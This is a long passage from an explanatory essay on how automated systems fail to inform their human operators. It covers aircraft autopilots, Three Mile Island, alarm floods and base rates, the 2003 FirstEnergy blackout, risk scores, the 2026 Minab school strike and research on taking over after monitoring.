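In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989, published by the Royal Society in 1990), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman used this accident to argue that the defect was poor feedback, and that people were wrong to blame too much automation. His short account suggests that the autopilot hid a slow loss of engine power until the crew had no time to find the cause, but the flight engineer noticed the engine straight away and the crew had more than three minutes. The autopilot did hide how little control remained. This is a narrower point, but it still supports Norman's argument.

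He asks the reader to imagine a captain who hands over the controls, either to an autopilot or to a first officer flying by hand. From the captain's point of view, someone or something else is flying in both cases. But a first officer who had to keep turning the wheel further would probably mention it and wonder aloud what was happening, while the autopilot makes the same corrections silently.

Norman cites a crew's report of a fuel leak. The autopilot had turned the wheel to compensate for the growing imbalance between the wings, and no one had noticed. The second officer then remarked that the level in one tank was dropping although all three engines were drawing from another. He did not know why, but his remark led the captain to look around the cockpit and see that the wheel was off centre. By the time the crew had confirmed the leak, the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.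 In an informal re-enactment that Norman later took part in, held in a NASA simulator, the second officer again missed the wheel's position, even though he had read the report.

Norman's third case, the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft landing on Cape Cod, involved no automation. The captain had become incapacitated, possibly from a heart attack. The first officer called out that they were too low and got no answer, but this captain, who was also president of the airline, rarely answered. Norman uses the case to show that a lack of feedback is dangerous whether a person or an autopilot is flying. The case also weakens his comparison between autopilots and human colleagues, because the captain gave no more warning than an autopilot would have. In a United Airlines simulator study that Norman cites, captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the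 aircraft hit the ground.

Norman attributed the missing feedback to how engineers define their task. A device can keep an aircraft's wings level without informing anyone, so engineers consider the design finished once it works. People need the information only when the device reaches its limits. Norman concluded that automation was at an awkward intermediate stage, where it could take over routine work but could not handle every abnormality or communicate with people about what it was doing. He argued that designers should make it either less or more intelligent. In a later essay, he wrote that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there".

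He admitted that nobody knew how to build a machine that could detect problems in general and report them without becoming a nagging "back-seat driver". Any competent programmer could write a monitor for unusual wheel movement or a leaking tank, but the next accident would involve some other system.

The NTSB's analysis points to a simpler measure, a procedure in China Airlines' training manual. After an engine failure, pilots were told to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred, then disconnect the autopilot and finish trimming by hand before switching it back on. A captain who did this would have felt the aircraft pulling to the right. But flying by hand takes attention, and the NTSB noted that keeping the autopilot on had spared the captain that work while the crew dealt with the engine. Unlike a gauge or a warning, the procedure provides feedback only if a busy crew remembers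 to use it.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On flight 006, the crew could at least see the relevant evidence on the control wheel. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the indicator that operators relied on did not measure what they needed to know.

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, as intended. The control system then cut the power that held the valve open, but the valve stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had power, so it went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

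Cooling water escaped through the open relief valve for more than two hours before someone shut a second valve in the same line. Meanwhile, the operators believed from a misleading water-level reading that the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Part of the reactor core melted. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, a sign that the valve was open, but there had been a leak into that pipe before the accident, so the operators already had a harmless explanation for the heat.

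The light was either on or off, but the valve could be open or closed whatever the control system had commanded, which made four possible situations. A valve that had closed on command looked the same on the panel as one that had stuck open. Explaining the design to the operators would not have been enough, as with the CLIMB display in Degani and Heymann's autopilot example.

A sensor on the valve itself would have helped, although sensors fail too. Showing the command and the measured position side by side is better than showing either alone, because when they disagree the operator can see that something is wrong, even before anyone knows which is correct.

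Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, credit the accident with making "human error" a prominent topic among engineers, psychologists and regulators.

### Alarm floods

The operators at Three Mile Island also had too many alarms. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that more than 100 went off in the first few minutes, and that the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

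A single fault can set off many alarms because each instrument usually has its own. When a pump stops, flow falls, then pressure and temperature change, and each reading crosses its threshold separately. Even if every alarm is correct, the operator has to work out which one came from the original fault and which ones came from its effects, while new alarms push earlier ones off the screen. Norman criticised the practice of giving each instrument a single threshold and a buzzer because the alarms multiplied and were generally unreliable.

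Industrial guidance now sets limits on alarm rates. Under both EEMUA 191, a British guide, and ISA-18.2, the American standard for the process industries, an acceptable long-run average for one operator is about one alarm every ten minutes, and the most an operator can manage is about two in that time. ISA-18.2 defines the start of an alarm flood as ten or more alarms reaching an operator within ten minutes, and a plant should spend less than about 1% of its time in flood.

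The separate limit on floods is necessary because an average can hide them. One alarm every ten minutes comes to 144 a day. A plant could stay within that average and still produce 100 of the day's alarms in the five minutes after a pump failure, which is when the operator most needs to read them. The limits also only count alarms, so a plant can meet them by deleting useful alarms as easily as useless ones.

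Important information can also get lost much more slowly. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe operators who have to follow a changing process through the "keyhole" of a computer screen. The computer may hold hundreds of pages of data, but the operator sees one or two at a time and has to know which to open.

Even the right page may not help if it shows only current values. To illustrate this, Woods and colleagues reconstructed a critical computer display from the Apollo 13 mission as it looked just before, during and just after the explosion on board, and plotted the oxygen tank's pressure over the same seconds on a graph. Someone reading a column of numbers has to remember the previous value to notice a change, but a graph makes the change visible.

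### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

Even if alarms arrive slowly enough to read, most of them may be false. Suppose an alarm system checks a machine at regular intervals. Let p be the probability that the machine has a fault at any one check, h the hit rate (the probability that the alarm sounds if there is a fault) and f the false-alarm rate (the probability that it sounds if there is none). The alarm can sound for two reasons. There is a fault and the system detects it, which has probability p·h, or there is no fault and the system sounds anyway, which has probability (1−p)·f. The chance that an alarm is true is the first of these divided by the total:

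P(fault given alarm) = p·h / (p·h + (1−p)·f)

Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and the alarm has a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 100,000 checks there will be about 100 faults, and the alarm will sound for 99 of them. It will also sound on 4,995 of the 99,900 checks without a fault. Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms, or about 2%, are true, so an operator who dismisses an alarm will be right about 98% of the time, even though the system detects nearly every fault.

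The alarm is still useful because it raises the probability of a fault from 0.1% to about 2%. On these figures, an operator should investigate whenever missing a fault would be more than about 51 times as bad as having to do a check. In a power plant or a hospital, that will usually be true of a serious fault.

The difficulty is that operators rarely have only one alarm. With twenty of them, each checking its machine once a minute, an operator would receive about one false alarm a minute. That is ten in ten minutes, enough to count as a flood under ISA-18.2 even though nothing is wrong. If each takes three minutes to investigate, every hour brings three hours of work. The operator has to ignore most of them and will reasonably start with the kinds that have usually been false. Some people go further, and Norman cites an article from 1989 entitled *Why are people turning off our alarms?*

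A habit of ignoring alarms can become dangerous when conditions change. If the plant is already in trouble and the fault rate rises to 0.1, the same alarm has a 69% chance of being true, but it sounds the same as it did when faults were rare and the operator learned to ignore it.

Raising the alarm's threshold makes it sound less often, but also makes it miss more faults. How many more it misses depends on how well the sensor separates normal readings from those taken during a fault. The table assumes that both kinds of readings follow bell curves of the same width, spaced so that the first row matches the example above.

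| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Chance that an alarm is true | False alarms in 100,000 checks | Faults missed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 2% | 4,995 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 9% | 999 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 0.81 | 45% | 100 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 0.60 | 86% | 10 | 40 |

To make alarms true almost half the time, the designer has to accept missing 19 faults in 100 instead of one. Designers often prefer the first row because people are more likely to blame them for a missed fault than for an alarm that an operator ignored. But an operator who ignores nine out of ten alarms in the first row, and picks which ones no better than chance, will miss about 90 faults in 100, far more than the alarm misses in any other row. A better sensor or a second independent measurement can reduce both missed faults and false alarms. So can a display that shows how likely a fault is, rather than only whether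 the alarm has gone off, which a later section covers.

### FirstEnergy's silent alarms

Operators also draw conclusions from the absence of alarms. On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread across parts of the American Midwest and Northeast and Ontario, Canada, affecting an area with about 50 million people, according to the investigators' *Interim Report* (2003). Much of the trouble began in the Ohio control room of the electricity company FirstEnergy, where the alarms had stopped working almost two hours before the blackout.

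*August 14th Blackout*, the official final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes how FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing a single event. New data piled up and overflowed the memory set aside for it. The rest of the system generally kept collecting accurate measurements, so the company's computers still held the information its operators needed.

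| Time | Event | What reached the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls | The last valid alarm |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line disconnects and reconnects | No alarm; a neighbouring company, AEP, phones at 14:32 |
| 14:41 | The main alarm server fails | Nothing from the computer support staff, who receive an automatic page |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails | Again nothing from the support staff, who receive another page |
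| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line hits a tree and disconnects | No alarm |
| 15:08 | Support staff restart the main server | No word of the restart; the alarms remain frozen |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line hits a tree and disconnects | No alarm |
| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line disconnects for good | No alarm; AEP phones again |
| 15:42 | | An operator tells the support staff that the alarms are not working |

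The backup server failed because the transfer had moved the alarm program across in its stalled state. The restart at 15:08 then repeated the problem of the valve light at Three Mile Island. Diagnostic software showed that all the expected programs were running, so the support staff believed they had fixed the server. But the check did not show whether the programs were doing their jobs, and the staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming through.

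There were other signs that something was wrong. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take as long as 59 seconds. Paper charts on the control room wall kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading, and there is no evidence that anyone noticed. A log entry timed 14:14 records the loss of alarms, but the investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote it then or later.

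Operators also received calls from a nuclear plant, AEP, their own field staff and the organisations that coordinate the regional grid. When AEP reported the first disconnection, the operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant because his own system had shown nothing. That was a mistake, since he could have checked the state of the circuit breakers, but it was a predictable one for someone who thought the alarms were working.

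In the earlier example, if a working alarm with a hit rate of 0.99 stays silent, the chance of a fault is about 1 in 95,000. If the alarm is dead, its silence provides no information and the chance is still 1 in 1,000, about 95 times higher. The operator hears nothing in either case. As a side effect, frequent false alarms can make a dead alarm easier to notice, because a long silence becomes unusual. If a working alarm made one check a minute and gave a false alarm on 5% of checks, the chance of hearing nothing for the 88 minutes between 14:14 and 15:42 would be only about 1%, assuming that false alarms occur independently.

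An alarm can also stop because of a rule in its design, as the stall warning on Air France 447 did at very low airspeeds. A later section discusses that flight.

Staff can also miss alarms that work. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw the reliability of FirstEnergy's part of the grid, received alarms about the company's circuit breakers, but its staff missed them. Each alarm named only the breaker, so an operator had to look up which line it belonged to and often search again to see what that line affected. Around 15:00, MISO's analysis software also listed several hundred possible violations of the grid's limits. MISO's staff did not learn until that evening, when they reviewed the breaker log, that the Harding–Chamberlin line had disconnected.

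An alarm system can include an alarm for its own failure, but FirstEnergy's did not. In one common method, the system sends a regular signal, called a "heartbeat", to a separate device that sounds an alarm if the signal stops. At FirstEnergy, a heartbeat that showed only that the program was running could have missed the failure, as the restart diagnostics did. A better test feeds an artificial fault into the system and checks that it produces an alarm.

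A warning that alarms have failed must also reach the people who depend on them. When FirstEnergy's servers failed, they paged only the support staff. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the body that set reliability standards for the North American grid, found that these staff had no formal procedure for telling the operators. Operators who knew of the failure could have searched their screens by hand for changes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force considered this possible but slow, because the relevant data was spread over many displays.

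Even with working alarms, FirstEnergy's operators might not have found the disconnected lines in time. The lines disconnected because they hit overgrown trees while carrying power within their ratings, not because the alarms failed. After a large generating unit shut down at 13:31, FirstEnergy also did not check whether its network could survive another loss. NERC judged that each cause it identified was necessary for the blackout.

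## Records and risk scores that leave out decisive facts

At FirstEnergy, the computers held accurate measurements that the stalled alarm program never passed on. A decision support system can also lose facts when it works as designed, because its purpose is to condense a lot of material so a person can take it in quickly. Hospital software reduces a patient's record to a risk score, and a military system reduces years of imagery and reports to a label and a set of coordinates. The person deciding may never see a fact that would have changed the decision.

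Merging sources can hide that they disagree, or that one copied another. A ranking shows the order of cases but not how far apart they are, so the top case may be urgent or almost as minor as the next one. Cases can also get the same score for different reasons, which the score doesn't show. Summaries tend to leave out the date of each fact, the doubts of whoever recorded it, and any objection a colleague raised.

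### Why a summary cannot add information

A theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, sets a limit on what any summary can contain. Let W be the fact the operator cares about, such as whether a patient is ill. Let D be the data and S a summary computed from D. The mutual information I(W; D) measures, in bits, how much knowing D reduces uncertainty about W on average. If S depends on W only through D, then:

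I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

In words, a summary cannot carry more information about the world than the data it was made from. The proof is short. There are two ways to break down what D and S together reveal about W:

I(W; D, S) = I(W; D) + I(W; S | D) = I(W; S) + I(W; D | S)

The term I(W; S | D) is the information about W that the summary adds for someone who already has the data. It is zero because the summary came from the data. Rearranging gives I(W; S) = I(W; D) − I(W; D | S). The last term, which is never negative, is exactly the information lost in the summary, which someone who has read only the summary could still learn from the data.

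A summary sometimes leaves out details without losing any useful information. For example, the number of heads in 100 tosses is enough to estimate how biased a coin is, and knowing the order of the tosses would not improve the estimate.

The theorem compares a summary with all the data behind it, which may be much more than the operator would otherwise have seen. An analyst can learn more from software that merges ten databases than from the one database she would have opened herself. The theorem also assumes an ideal reader with unlimited time who knows how every entry in a record relates to the outcome. Clinicians lack both the time and the knowledge, and a model fitted to a hundred thousand earlier patients can help them see a pattern they would have missed in a patient's record.

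### A hundred patients with the same score

Suppose a hospital's software gives a hundred patients the same 10% risk of a dangerous complication, but the patients actually belong to two groups.

| Group | Patients | Risk for each | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 80 | 2.5% | 2 |
| Higher risk | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| All | 100 | 10% on average | 10 |

The hospital treats anyone whose risk is above 20%. A clinician who sees only the score treats nobody and misses all 10 cases, while one who can tell the groups apart treats 20 people, including 8 of the 10.

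A hospital that checked the score's calibration would find nothing wrong, because 10% of the patients who receive a score of 10% develop the complication. The uncertainty about whether any one of these patients will develop it is about 0.47 bits, and knowing the patient's group removes about 0.14 bits of that. Within this hundred, the score removes none, because every patient has the same score. It may still be useful across the whole hospital, where it separates these patients from others at 1% or 60%.

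How much the loss matters depends on the treatment threshold. If the hospital treated only patients above 50%, nobody in either group would qualify, and the clinician would lose nothing by not knowing which group a patient was in. With a threshold of 5%, a clinician who had only the score would treat all 100 patients, including 90 who did not need it.

The remedy depends on whether the difference between the groups was recorded. If the difference is a laboratory result that is in the record but not in the model, a clinician could look it up, or the developer could add it to the model, which would then produce scores of 2.5% and 40%. Both remedies would work equally well, because the harm comes from leaving out the result. If nobody recorded the difference, neither will help, and someone has to examine the patients.

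### When people decide better with a summary

An obvious objection to the theorem is that nobody has time to read all the data. If 20 of 100 patients are at higher risk and each full record takes five minutes to read, reading all 100 takes more than eight hours. A clinician with one hour can read 12 records, and if she picks them at random, she can expect to find two or three of the higher-risk patients. A list that sorts the patients into the two risk groups contains less information than the records, but it is far more useful to her because it identifies all 20 at once.

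Good evidence supports this reply. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' judgements with predictions from a formula or other fixed rule. The fixed rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better than the experts in 33–47% of the studies and substantially worse in only 6–16%. The experts did relatively worse when the data included clinical interviews, so richer information does not reliably help the person who receives it.

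The psychologist Paul Meehl, who started this line of research, described its best-known exception in 1954. A formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema on a given evening, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare. Dawes, Faust and Meehl cautioned in 1989 that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many such exceptions and become less accurate overall.

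A summary is likely to work better than the full file when the reader has little time, the same few facts decide most cases, and the summary includes those facts. It is dangerous when it omits a rare fact that would reverse the decision, especially if the mistake can't be undone or the fact would have taken only a moment to read.

### Copied reports and old records

Whether a reader can trust a summary often depends on where its information came from. Suppose a site is equally likely to be a military base or not, and a report calling it a base is four times as likely if it is one than if it isn't. One such report raises the probability to 80%. A second, independent report raises it to 94%, and five independent reports raise it to 99.9%. But if the other four reports are copies of the first, the probability is still 80%. If a display lists five matching reports without their origins, the reader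 can't tell whether they are independent or copied.

Dates have a similar effect. Suppose 2% of sites change their use every year, and a database holds 500 records last checked a year ago and 500 last checked ten years ago. About 2% of the newer records will be wrong, and about 18% of the older ones. Without dates, analysts can only assign each record a 10% chance of being wrong, as with the hundred patients. If they have time to recheck half of the database, they will find about half of the errors by choosing records at random, but about 90% if they can see the dates and start with the oldest. The 2% rate is invented, but seeing the dates helps whenever older records are less reliable.

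### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported a toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

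The Pentagon had not released its investigation by mid-October 2026. Bloomberg's sources said senior officials intended to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, while the Pentagon said the work was continuing. Most of the public account of what went wrong therefore comes from unnamed officials.

The school building was once inside a naval compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to Just Security, a fence went up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. The school also had a website and had been visible online for years. But the target data that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplied to US Central Command, which ran the operation, still labelled the building as part of the base.

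The New Indian Express, citing Bloomberg, reported that a U.S. intelligence analyst identified some of the changes as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, and the old classification stayed in place.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, adds that the official target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two intelligence databases have never had a link to it. The article should not count as independent confirmation of the 2019 note, because the Los Angeles Times report appears to share Bloomberg's reporting: The Decoder describes the DIA as responding to questions from Bloomberg.

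Planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to Air Force Times, Maven combines satellite imagery, drone feeds, radar data and intercepted signals in a single interface. It can also suggest targets and help rank them. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said the collapse of diplomatic talks had left only days to assess and approve them.

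Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders still reviewed the proposed target. Officials told Bloomberg that confidence in the military classification remained high throughout. But if every reviewer relied on the same record, their agreement added little evidence beyond the record itself, as with the copied reports. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine asked why the school "continued to be revalidated" after an analyst had raised concerns, what formal procedure analysts have for reporting such concerns, and what happens to a target once they do (Kaine, 2026).

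One group whose job was to look for civilians did not review the site. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Bloomberg's sources.

### Who was supposed to check the date?

Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI, expecting Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to the officials in Bloomberg's account, which Hindustan Times also reported. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. A source told Bloomberg that after the attack the company built new tools to recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

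The staff's reported expectation and Palantir's reply could both be accurate. If they are, the staff believed that the software was checking for old intelligence, while the company believed that this was the military's job. That is what Woods and Sarter called a coordination breakdown. The absence of a warning from Maven would then have been as uninformative as the silence of FirstEnergy's alarms, because no working check was running. The new tools suggest that such a check was feasible, but not that anyone had promised it earlier.

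CNN's sources gave a different account in July 2026. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports CNN's finding that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old information, and that commanders set them aside. A later CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen), quotes two sources who said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets.

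Bloomberg reported that the warning was missing, while CNN reported that it was present and people overrode it, so the two accounts point to different failures. They may concern different software, since Bloomberg describes what staff expected of Maven and CNN describes warnings in the military's own databases. If so, one system stored the age of the record, another stored the observation that the site had changed, and the commanders had only the record's age. CNN's sources also said that a separate surveillance tool had detected changes, but that this information never reached the targeting database. The agreement between the two reports on this point is the best support for it, although some of the same officials may have spoken to both organisations.

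CNN's account also suggests why commanders might have dismissed the alerts. Much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old, and analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first. A warning about age would then have appeared on many fixed targets. Most of these were probably still military, so the warning would usually have seemed like a false alarm.

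That explains the decision but doesn't justify it, because the next check would have taken little time. Albergotti (2026) notes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that an internet search could have revealed the school, and that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Spending ten minutes searching for each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or about two working days for ten analysts.

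### Was AI to blame?

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blamed the people who collect intelligence and maintain target lists. A fixed site like this one would have come from a list the military had built up over decades. The sources said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. Officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026) in March also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

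This view is persuasive about where the wrong label came from, but it leaves open whether people checked the label less carefully because they trusted the software, as officials describing the Pentagon's investigation later claimed. The suggestion that AI would have caught the error also assumes that someone would have asked it to check. By Albergotti's own account, reviewers normally request a detailed image comparison after noticing something odd, and people with outdated information had little reason to notice anything. It is unclear whether anyone requested one.

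In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof accommodates both sides. She thinks bad data probably led to the strike, and that AI can spread the effects of bad data much faster and more widely. She also warns of automation bias, which a later section covers. But she mainly blames how the Pentagon selects targets and its decision to abandon earlier measures against civilian harm. It seems right to focus on the process, because an old label could have passed the same reviews without Maven. The unreleased report might show whether Maven made that more likely.

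The right fix depends on which of these accounts is correct. A link between the databases would have brought the 2019 note to the targeting staff, but only if the database had a place for an analyst's objection. Showing the age of the record more prominently would have helped only if commanders did not already know it. If they knew and went ahead, a rule that blocks approval of a target until someone has rechecked it is more promising. The Decoder reports that the military has an optional procedure for checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it here.

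### Screeners who could look beyond the score

People can do better when they have something to compare with the machine's output. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners decide whether a call warrants an investigation, and since 2016 a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from the county's administrative records.

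For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, so some families received the wrong score. The screeners were not told which scores were wrong. The researchers could later work out the correct scores and compare them with the ones the screeners saw.

The screeners' decisions changed after the tool was introduced, so they were paying attention to it. But they were less likely to follow a score that misstated the risk than a correct one, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had also heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records themselves. In terms of the data processing inequality, an ideal reader loses no information from a faulty summary as long as the original data is also available.

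The corrected score is only an estimate of risk, so a decision that agrees with it is not necessarily right for the child. The screeners worked in one county, and many would have had experience making these decisions without a score. The researchers also did not set out to show that screeners caught every error. Still, these were real decisions by professionals, and they are evidence against the assumption that people shown a score will simply obey it.

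By contrast, the reviewers of the Minab target reportedly had the label and other material consistent with it, but did not see the system that held the note contradicting it. Adding another reviewer with the same file would probably not have helped, but giving an existing reviewer a second, independent source might have.

### Measuring what each party could still contribute

Designers would like to know in advance whether a person has information that the machine lacks, and the reverse. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure this in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*. They imagine a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees only the decisions a person or a model has made, and calculate the best average result it could achieve. They then give it another piece of information and recalculate. The improvement is the value of that information beyond what the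 existing decisions reflect.

To apply the method to the hundred patients, suppose that treating someone who would develop the complication gains four points, and treating someone who would not loses one point. Treatment is then worthwhile when the risk is above 20%, the threshold used earlier. Suppose also that a clinician can recognise half of the 20 higher-risk patients by examining them, while an unused laboratory test would identify all of them.

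| Information available | Patients treated | Cases reached | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score and clinician's judgement | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Score, judgement and laboratory test | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| Certain knowledge of who will fall ill | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The score and the clinician's judgement together do 10 points better than the score alone, but no better than the judgement alone within this group. Adding the test would gain another 10 points. A hospital with these results should put the test result in the model or on the clinician's screen; urging the clinician to pay more attention to the score would not help.

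Guo and colleagues used the measure to compare AI models for reading chest X-rays, among other tasks. Two models can be equally accurate on their own, but one may be more useful to a radiologist because it detects findings that radiologists miss.

The measure gives the most an ideal user could gain, and real users may gain much less. It requires a record of many past decisions with known outcomes, and agreement on how bad each kind of error is. Hospitals often have such records. A military seldom learns the true use of every site on its target list, but it could recheck a random sample of old entries against current imagery and public sources. This would show how many stored labels in the sample were wrong, and how many of those errors the dates or the analysts' notes would have revealed.

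## Taking over after a long period of monitoring

Operators who have spent a long time only watching a machine work can fail even when they have all the information they need. Bainbridge described most of this out-of-the-loop problem in 1983.

An operator's attention can fade within half an hour, and their skill can fade over months or years. An operator who has lost track of the situation also needs time to catch up. Endsley treats detecting a failure and understanding the system's state as separate difficulties. A louder alarm can help a driver who has stopped watching the road, but it doesn't restore a pilot's manual flying skills.

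People can miss a failure even when they are not tired. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people performed two flight tasks by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and occasionally missed a fault. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the faults the system missed. The participants could evidently monitor a gauge, but they put their attention elsewhere when the automation seemed dependable and they had other work to do.

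### From active to passive

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris studied how the level of automation affects people's understanding. They gave participants a navigation task and an expert system, which is software that uses rules to reach a decision. Depending on the condition, participants decided alone, received the system's recommendations, had to approve its choice, could veto its choice, or only watched. The system then failed, and participants had to decide without it.

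Participants who had left more of the decision to the system took longer to decide after the failure, and slow decisions were associated with low situation awareness. They still knew the basic facts but were worse at working out what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing. Someone who is given a route, rather than having to choose one, can read the same information without comparing the options.

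The results of later experiments sometimes conflicted on which kind of automation causes problems. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people worked on a changing control task in which the automation failed several times. They recovered worst when the machine had been carrying out the actions for them. But their situation awareness was higher when the machine chose between options, which is evidence against the idea that leaving decisions to a machine always reduces understanding.

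*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments and ranked the systems by degree of automation. The degree is higher when the machine takes on later stages of the task (choosing and acting rather than collecting and analysing) or does more of the work within a stage. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm was most likely once the machine selected actions rather than only analysing information.

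Whether more automation is worthwhile depends on how often it fails. Suppose that in 100,000 trips, a system with less automation has 30 routine accidents and one with more automation has 5. Suppose also that when the automation fails, operators of the first system fail to recover 10% of the time, and operators of the second 30% of the time.

| Automation failures in 100,000 trips | Accidents with less automation | Accidents with more automation |
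|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 20 |
| 100 | 40 | 35 |
| 200 | 50 | 65 |

On these invented figures, more automation is safer as long as it fails less than about once in 800 trips. Making the automation more reliable helps, but operators then see fewer failures and may respond to each one less well. With 50 failures, they would have to mishandle 60% of them before the advantage disappeared. A real designer would rarely know the recovery rates, because there would be few failures to count.

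### Do control rooms show the same trade-off?

The human factors researcher David Kaber questioned how useful this approach was to designers, partly because individual experiments showed inconsistent trends. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning, also responding to Kaber, raised a more basic doubt about whether anyone could use experimental data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, since they regard the behaviour of such systems as essentially unpredictable. They preferred to study complex work directly and draw design principles from what they found.

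In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they later tested for the trade-off with professional operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and did not find it.

Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in 2020 that the study had not properly tested the lumberjack effect. They objected to its choice of automation and how it assessed situation awareness, and thought the sample might have been too small to detect an effect. They also said the operators' own ratings gave the lumberjack effect some support. Their most serious objection was that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not test both sides of the trade-off.

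The reply weakens the evidence against the trade-off in control rooms but does not provide evidence for it. Much of the evidence for the trade-off still comes from laboratory tasks that people learn in hours. Professional crews have years of training, written procedures and colleagues who may notice what they miss, any of which could reduce the effect. It seems reasonable to expect some loss of readiness in complex work, but the laboratory results are a poor guide to how large that loss would be in a power plant.

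### Hands on the wheel, and a picture of the road

Studies of automated driving have produced many more measurements of takeovers. Researchers usually define takeover time as the time from a takeover request, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, to the driver's first response, such as touching the wheel, steering or braking. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues, the average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds.

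Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and when the takeover request used sound or vibration. They responded more slowly when holding a device or doing a visual task. In conditions where the average time was longer, times also varied more between drivers. A carmaker that allows only the average time will therefore give many drivers too little time, particularly in the conditions where takeovers are slowest.

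A slow takeover may only mean that the person had no reason to hurry. Eriksson and Stanton reported in 2017 that drivers who were not under time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) also cites evidence that people resume control more slowly when they feel no time pressure or are doing several things at once. In a simulator study by Gold and colleagues, drivers reacted sooner with five seconds of warning than with seven, but handled the takeover worse.

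A driver who hears a chime can grip the wheel quickly, without first looking at the traffic. To steer safely, the driver must also find the other cars, judge how fast each is moving, and choose a path between them. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured how long the first two steps take by showing 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting from 1 to 20 seconds. Participants then placed the cars on a plan of the road and estimated their relative speeds. Their placements stopped improving after about 7 to 12 seconds, but their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

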